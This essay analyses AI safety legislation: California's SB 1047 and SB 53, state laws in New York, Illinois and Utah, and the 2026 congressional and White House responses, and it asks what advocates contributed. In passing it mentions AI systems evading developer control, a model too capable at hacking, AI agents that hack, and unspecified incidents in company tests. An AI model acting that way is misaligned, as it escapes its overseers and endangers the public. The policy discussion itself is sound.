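A party that acts alone can be more ambitious, but its opponents can later undo what it passes. Democrats passed large clean energy subsidies in 2022 without any Republican votes. Three years later, Republicans cut many of them in a tax and spending bill, the same one from which the Senate had removed a moratorium on state AI laws. An incremental law might do some good even if it lasted only three years, but a ban on superintelligence would have to survive every change of government for as long as anyone was able to build it.

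## Which strategy changed policy? California's laws and the events of 2026

Advocates seldom know which of their efforts will get a law passed, but two California bills offer an unusual chance to find out. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both, and both dealt with the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

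### Why credit is hard to assign

While the legislature was considering the California bills, lobbyists negotiated the text, sponsors commissioned polls and AI researchers spoke to the press, so any of them could claim credit for the result.

Success rates can also mislead, because advocates choose which bills to support. Suppose one group endorses ten bills that each have a 90% chance of passing with or without its help. On average nine pass, but the group has contributed nothing. Another group supports ten bills that each have a 5% chance of passing and raises that chance to 20%. On average two pass, compared with 0.5 without the group's help.

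Political scientists have two methods for investigating what caused a policy decision. One is process tracing, in which a researcher studies a single decision and searches dated drafts, letters and interviews for the evidence they would expect to find if each rival explanation were true. Suppose an advocate claims to have persuaded a governor to add a clause to a bill. The claim can be ruled out if the clause was in the bill before they met, but it remains plausible if the clause first appeared the day after, although the governor may have met other people on the day of the meeting. A note from the governor's adviser attributing the clause to the advocate's memo would nearly settle the question, but researchers rarely find one.

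In a counterfactual comparison, researchers look for a similar case in which the advocates did something different. SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and two of the same sponsors, and both went to the same governor. But AI systems improved during the year between his decisions, and a change in Washington or in the industry could also explain the different result.

Outside events can matter more than anything advocates do. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is based on 247 interviews, held over four years, with people in and around the American federal government. He found that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately. A law becomes likely when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready and the people in power are willing to act. Kingdon called this a policy window. It may close within months, too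 soon for anyone to write a proposal from scratch.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied how disasters open such windows. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Earthquakes affected policy more than hurricanes did, partly because an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for reform after each earthquake. On this account, advocates can be important without causing an event or persuading any opponent, as long as officials use a proposal that the advocates prepared.

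### Two bills by the same author

SB 1047 would have required developers to take specific steps to prevent a catastrophe. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the June 2024 text. The developer could not have released a model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. From 2028, an outside auditor would have had to certify the developer's compliance. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their biggest customers were.

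Wiener amended the bill that August. Writing for one of the sponsors, Calvin presented the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as a response to concerns from industry, academics and open-source developers. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. OpenAI remained opposed, according to Gluck (2024) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

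SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose what they are doing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it "very light-touch". Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't set a standard the framework has to meet. They must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers.

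The table compares the two bills. The penalties listed for SB 1047 come from its June 2024 text, and the count of SB 53's supporters comes from the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, outside audits, no release of models with unreasonable risks | Published safety framework, report on each model, incident reports |
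| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
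| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice | Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) |
| Main frame | Preventing catastrophe | Transparency, public trust and innovation |
| AI companies | OpenAI opposed, Anthropic cautiously favourable after amendments | Anthropic in favour |
| Public case | A sponsor's poll in which 77% of Californians supported compulsory safety tests | 48 supporting organisations, including unions and the state Democratic Party |

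After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group led by Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had publicly criticised the bill. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended openness about safety practices, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener put those recommendations into SB 53 the following month. The state Senate had passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May, before the safety duties were added, so that vote does not show that senators unanimously supported them.

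### Three explanations for the signature

The most obvious explanation is that Wiener asked for less. SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047 from the start, and amendments weakened it further. The committee's analysis lists 13 changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Wiener dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let developers keep their risk assessments of internal models out of public view. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three days after the date on the amended text. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) noted that Anthropic was the first major AI company to do so.

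The dates fit the idea that concessions won support for the bill, although several trade associations still opposed it and Newsom signed it anyway. He had vetoed SB 1047 even after Wiener weakened it. Asking for less may therefore have been necessary in California but not sufficient.

A change in framing is harder to credit for SB 53 becoming law. The committee's analysis of SB 1047 began with a letter from AI company employees that mentioned human extinction, while the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) emphasized innovation, public trust and the state's leadership. But supporters of SB 1047 had used that language too. Calvin called it "light-touch, common-sense legislation", and a co-sponsor promised in a press release from Wiener's office (California Senate District 11) that it would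 prevent serious harm without compromising innovation. SB 53 also still covers loss of control, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user.

Newsom's explanation does not account for the difference either. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same limitation, and its revenue threshold narrows its coverage further. If that had been his decisive objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

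Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked a basis in "empirical evidence and science" fits his later decision to sign SB 53 better. By September 2025 he had a report from experts he had chosen, and SB 53's sponsors had matched the bill's provisions to the report's recommendations one by one. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, attacked SB 53 for dealing with "hypothetical" risks, much as Newsom had called for attention to "demonstrable" ones a year earlier. That argument was harder for him to accept after his own experts had found growing evidence of the risks. Who vouched for the bill probably mattered more than the changes in its wording.

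The remaining explanation is that defeat built up pressure for a second attempt. On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, claimed in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. Disappointed campaigners have good reason to say such things, but Newsom's veto message supports part of their claim. In it, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and promised to keep working on legislation. The veto led to the report, which in turn led to SB 53.

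SB 53 would probably not have existed in that form in 2025 without SB 1047. But public pressure didn't necessarily force Newsom to sign it. He may have wanted an AI safety law all along, provided the industry could accept it. His office also cited the federal government's failure to act. The US Senate had removed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws two months before SB 53 passed, so California could still pass its own.

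### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's RAISE Act supports the explanation that softer demands helped such laws pass. In June 2025 the state legislature passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalty from $30 million to $3 million. The final law takes effect in January 2027. New York had no earlier veto, so a state does not need a defeat of its own to pass such a law.

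A governor who follows California also has an easier decision, because companies that already publish a safety framework for one state can send much the same document to another. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented his law as a blueprint for other states, and New York's changes suggest that New York treated it as one.

Illinois has since adopted its own frontier safety law, SB 315, also without a veto like Newsom's. But a third state's law is weak evidence for any of the three explanations, because by then Illinois legislators could copy from California and New York and could also have learned from the campaign over SB 1047.

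Utah's HB 286, which failed, is more informative. It applied to the same models as SB 53 and used the same $500 million revenue threshold for its heaviest duties. It would have required published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections, and plans to protect children who use chatbots. Its author, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican in a Republican state. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died there.

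Fiefia's bill made almost the same modest demands that had succeeded in California, and it had an obvious appeal to conservative parents. Neither helped once the White House objected to any state regulation of AI developers. In June he unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote, so the bill does not seem to have hurt him much with Republican voters, and he plans to reintroduce it.

California's later laws bear on an older dispute over whether a weak law makes a stronger one less likely. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that Newsom signed two more AI safety bills in 2026. SB 813 provides for independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Wiener had given up compulsory audits to pass SB 53, yet the state returned to outside assessment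 within a year. Neither new law includes SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

### From the July incidents to the White House accord

Members of Congress were worried about AI before the accidents of summer 2026. At a House roundtable in April, the Republican Eli Crane asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction" (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). The Democrat Maxwell Frost said he had no faith that Congress would put safeguards in place. Anthropic had alarmed many of those present by announcing that one of its models was too good at hacking for general release.

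On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

After the Hugging Face break-in became public in July, other companies disclosed incidents of their own. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. The same day, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. Both bills came quickly, as Kingdon's theory would predict. The incidents may explain the FRONTIER Act's urgency, but not most of its contents, because its main ideas had already been public for seven weeks.

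In the following weeks, people inside the companies did more to raise the alarm. Employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Early in September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. The effect of his resignation on the Senate is unusually well documented. People who knew about the negotiations said at the time that it was a large part of why Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce the bill the following week.

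Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Its title resembles that of the employees' letter, which suggests that he knew of the letter, though he may already have held the same view. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him about slowing down. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that shares in AI-related companies fell worldwide when markets opened on Monday 14 September.

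President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax that day and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever wanted regulation that could bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on safeguards. Congress left to campaign without passing any.

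Two weeks after his "hoax" posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

It is unclear why Trump changed course. He may have wanted to reassure voters before the midterms, or to give Congress a reason not to legislate. Senators had been discussing a law requiring companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions, and the accord let the companies promise something similar without being legally required to do it.

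### Bills before Congress

By early December, Congress had still not passed a law on the safety of advanced AI, though members had introduced or announced many bills.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat), Obernolte (Republican) | Safety plans, incident reports and independent checks for the largest developers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | A means of shutting advanced systems down |
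| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Federal standards for tracking and controlling AI agents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Chris Murphy (Democrat) | A right to sue developers and operators when AI agents hack |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | A permanent ban, and a pause on advanced development |

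The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the bipartisan bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors in November. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". A new official in the Commerce Department would license the organisations that check developers.

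The bill could still leave advocates worse off. The version introduced in July would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites Trahan's office as saying that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If Congress passed the bill and then neglected to enforce it, Californians could have less protection than they do now. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which Fiefia objected to a three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

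After Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her outline of 19 November would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

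That would please advocates who thought the earlier text was too weak, but the bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate. There are some Republicans to work with, including Moran, one of three leaders of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation that more than two dozen members have joined. They want the caucus to investigate serious AI incidents as well as help write laws.

### What the advocates contributed

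The order of events in 2026 makes it hard to argue that advocacy groups caused Washington's sudden interest. The accidents happened in AI companies' own tests. A departing employee and several chief executives then did the most to frighten politicians, and they were effective partly because they did not work for advocacy groups. Advocates may have influenced them years earlier through research, friendships and public argument, but nobody has traced that influence.

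There is better evidence that advocates influenced later bills, much of it in the bills' wording. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The same two numbers appear in a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in autumn 2026. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, SB 53, Utah's bill and the FRONTIER Act comes from President Biden's executive order. The people who fought over those definitions in Sacramento therefore influenced where later negotiations began, though the copying does not show that drafters were persuaded, since they sometimes reuse a number merely to save effort.

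Independent assessment is a similar case. Fathom (2026), a non-profit, says it developed the idea of licensing organisations to compete in verifying AI companies' safety, and the FRONTIER Act adopts that model. This is Fathom's own account of its success, and confirming its part in the text would require dated drafts. Fathom did not get everything it wanted, as it asked for the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

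Having a proposal ready does not help much when those in power refuse to act. ControlAI had put a "kill switch" amendment to the British parliament months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the government still rejected the idea afterwards. News of the same incidents reached both California, where the governor was willing to sign legislation, and Congress, where the speaker was unwilling to hurry.

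Advocates also could not read the government's response to the danger they had warned about for years. In August the White House shared the outline of a voluntary security framework with a handful of technology companies. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right had to write a letter asking to see it, LaCasse reports, and the group Protect Democracy sued for its release.

### Concession or co-optation

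Protesters had been shouting outside AI companies' offices that development should slow down, and their chief executives later adopted that position. Whether the companies gave anything up depends on the rules they then supported.

OpenAI's position has shifted. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047 and said the federal government should handle the issue. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, an essay by a supporter of the bill, challenged the company to say whether it would accept the same duties in a federal law. In September 2026, OpenAI lobbied Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and said it would support global standards even if they slowed progress. This answers part of the challenge, but the company also asked for "meaningful action over policy perfection", which could describe either a strong law or a weak one.

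Anthropic's proposal was more specific. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft that would make developers test their most advanced models, disclose the findings and submit to independent evaluation. These duties would bind Anthropic, so by this report's earlier test the company was acting as an advocate. But the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe, and only by asking a federal judge. No other part of the government could suspend a model, and the draft would override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

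The company had reason to fear an official with the power to stop its work. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from a vindictive president, but advocates have to decide whether that protection is worth making it harder for a competent regulator to stop a reckless company.

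Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a report by Punchbowl News that the three senators had nearly agreed on their bill when disputes with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose risks to the public, which would have strengthened it. The company also objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, and removing that power would have weakened the bill. If the report is right, Anthropic had enough influence to hold up a bill that leading senators of both parties supported.

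The companies' new position is a real but incomplete concession to advocates who wanted testing and disclosure, because executives who once fought such requirements now accept them in principle. Advocates who wanted development to slow down have gained less. Neither the accord nor Anthropic's draft limits how fast anyone may build, and the companies have so far adopted these advocates' language without supporting a law that would slow development. Trahan's proposed audits of AI systems that build other AI systems come closer to meeting this demand, since they cover the work most likely to speed development up. The companies will have to say whether they support the audits.
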